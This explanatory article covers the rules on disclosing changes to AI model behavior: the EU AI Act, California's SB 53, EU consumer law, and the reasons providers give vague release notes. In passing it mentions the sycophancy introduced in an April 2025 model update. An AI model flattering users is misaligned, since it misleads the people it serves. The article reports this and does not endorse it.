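The EU's AI Act requires documentation but imposes no general duty to announce a change in behavior. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation up to date, supply it to regulators on request, and give certain information to companies that build on their models. Signatories of the EU's voluntary code of practice also agree to update the documentation for new versions and keep the old documents for ten years. A regulator could use these records to investigate a suspected change, but users have no right to see them.

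California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report must cover topics including intended uses and restrictions, but it need not list differences in behavior. Many updates that users notice are probably too small to count as substantial modifications.

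EU consumer law comes closer to requiring notice. Under the 2019 directive on digital content and services, a company must clearly inform consumers when it changes a continuing service beyond what is needed to keep it as promised. If the change makes the service noticeably worse, the company must give reasonable advance notice, and the consumer can usually cancel. This could apply to a chatbot subscription, though it is less clear whether a new tone or a higher refusal rate would qualify. The directive doesn't protect businesses that use an API.

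### Why providers don't announce everything

Providers have a security reason to be vague about some changes. Chauvin and colleagues list safety updates among the reasons providers modify models. A detailed note about a newly blocked jailbreak could help attackers find a variant that still works. This justifies withholding the details of a fix, but publishing a date and a new version number would reveal little to attackers.

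The number of changes also makes full disclosure difficult. Companies adjust prompts, tools, thinking time and serving software, often while running several experiments, and ChatGPT's release notes don't list every small change. An automatic identifier would take less work than a written note. In 2023, OpenAI added a "system fingerprint" to some API responses, a code that is meant to change with the configuration that serves the model. It helps developers date a change but doesn't reveal what changed. And because the provider generates the code, a matching fingerprint doesn't prove that nothing changed.

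Describing a change in behavior is also hard. In 2024, OpenAI could say only that users "tend to prefer" a new GPT-4o variant, The Decoder reported, because the company lacked good methods for measuring and explaining the differences. A company can't disclose a change it hasn't measured, such as the sycophancy in the April 2025 update. By October 2026, OpenAI could be more specific, and its notes on the GPT-6 Luna update listed regressions as well as goals.
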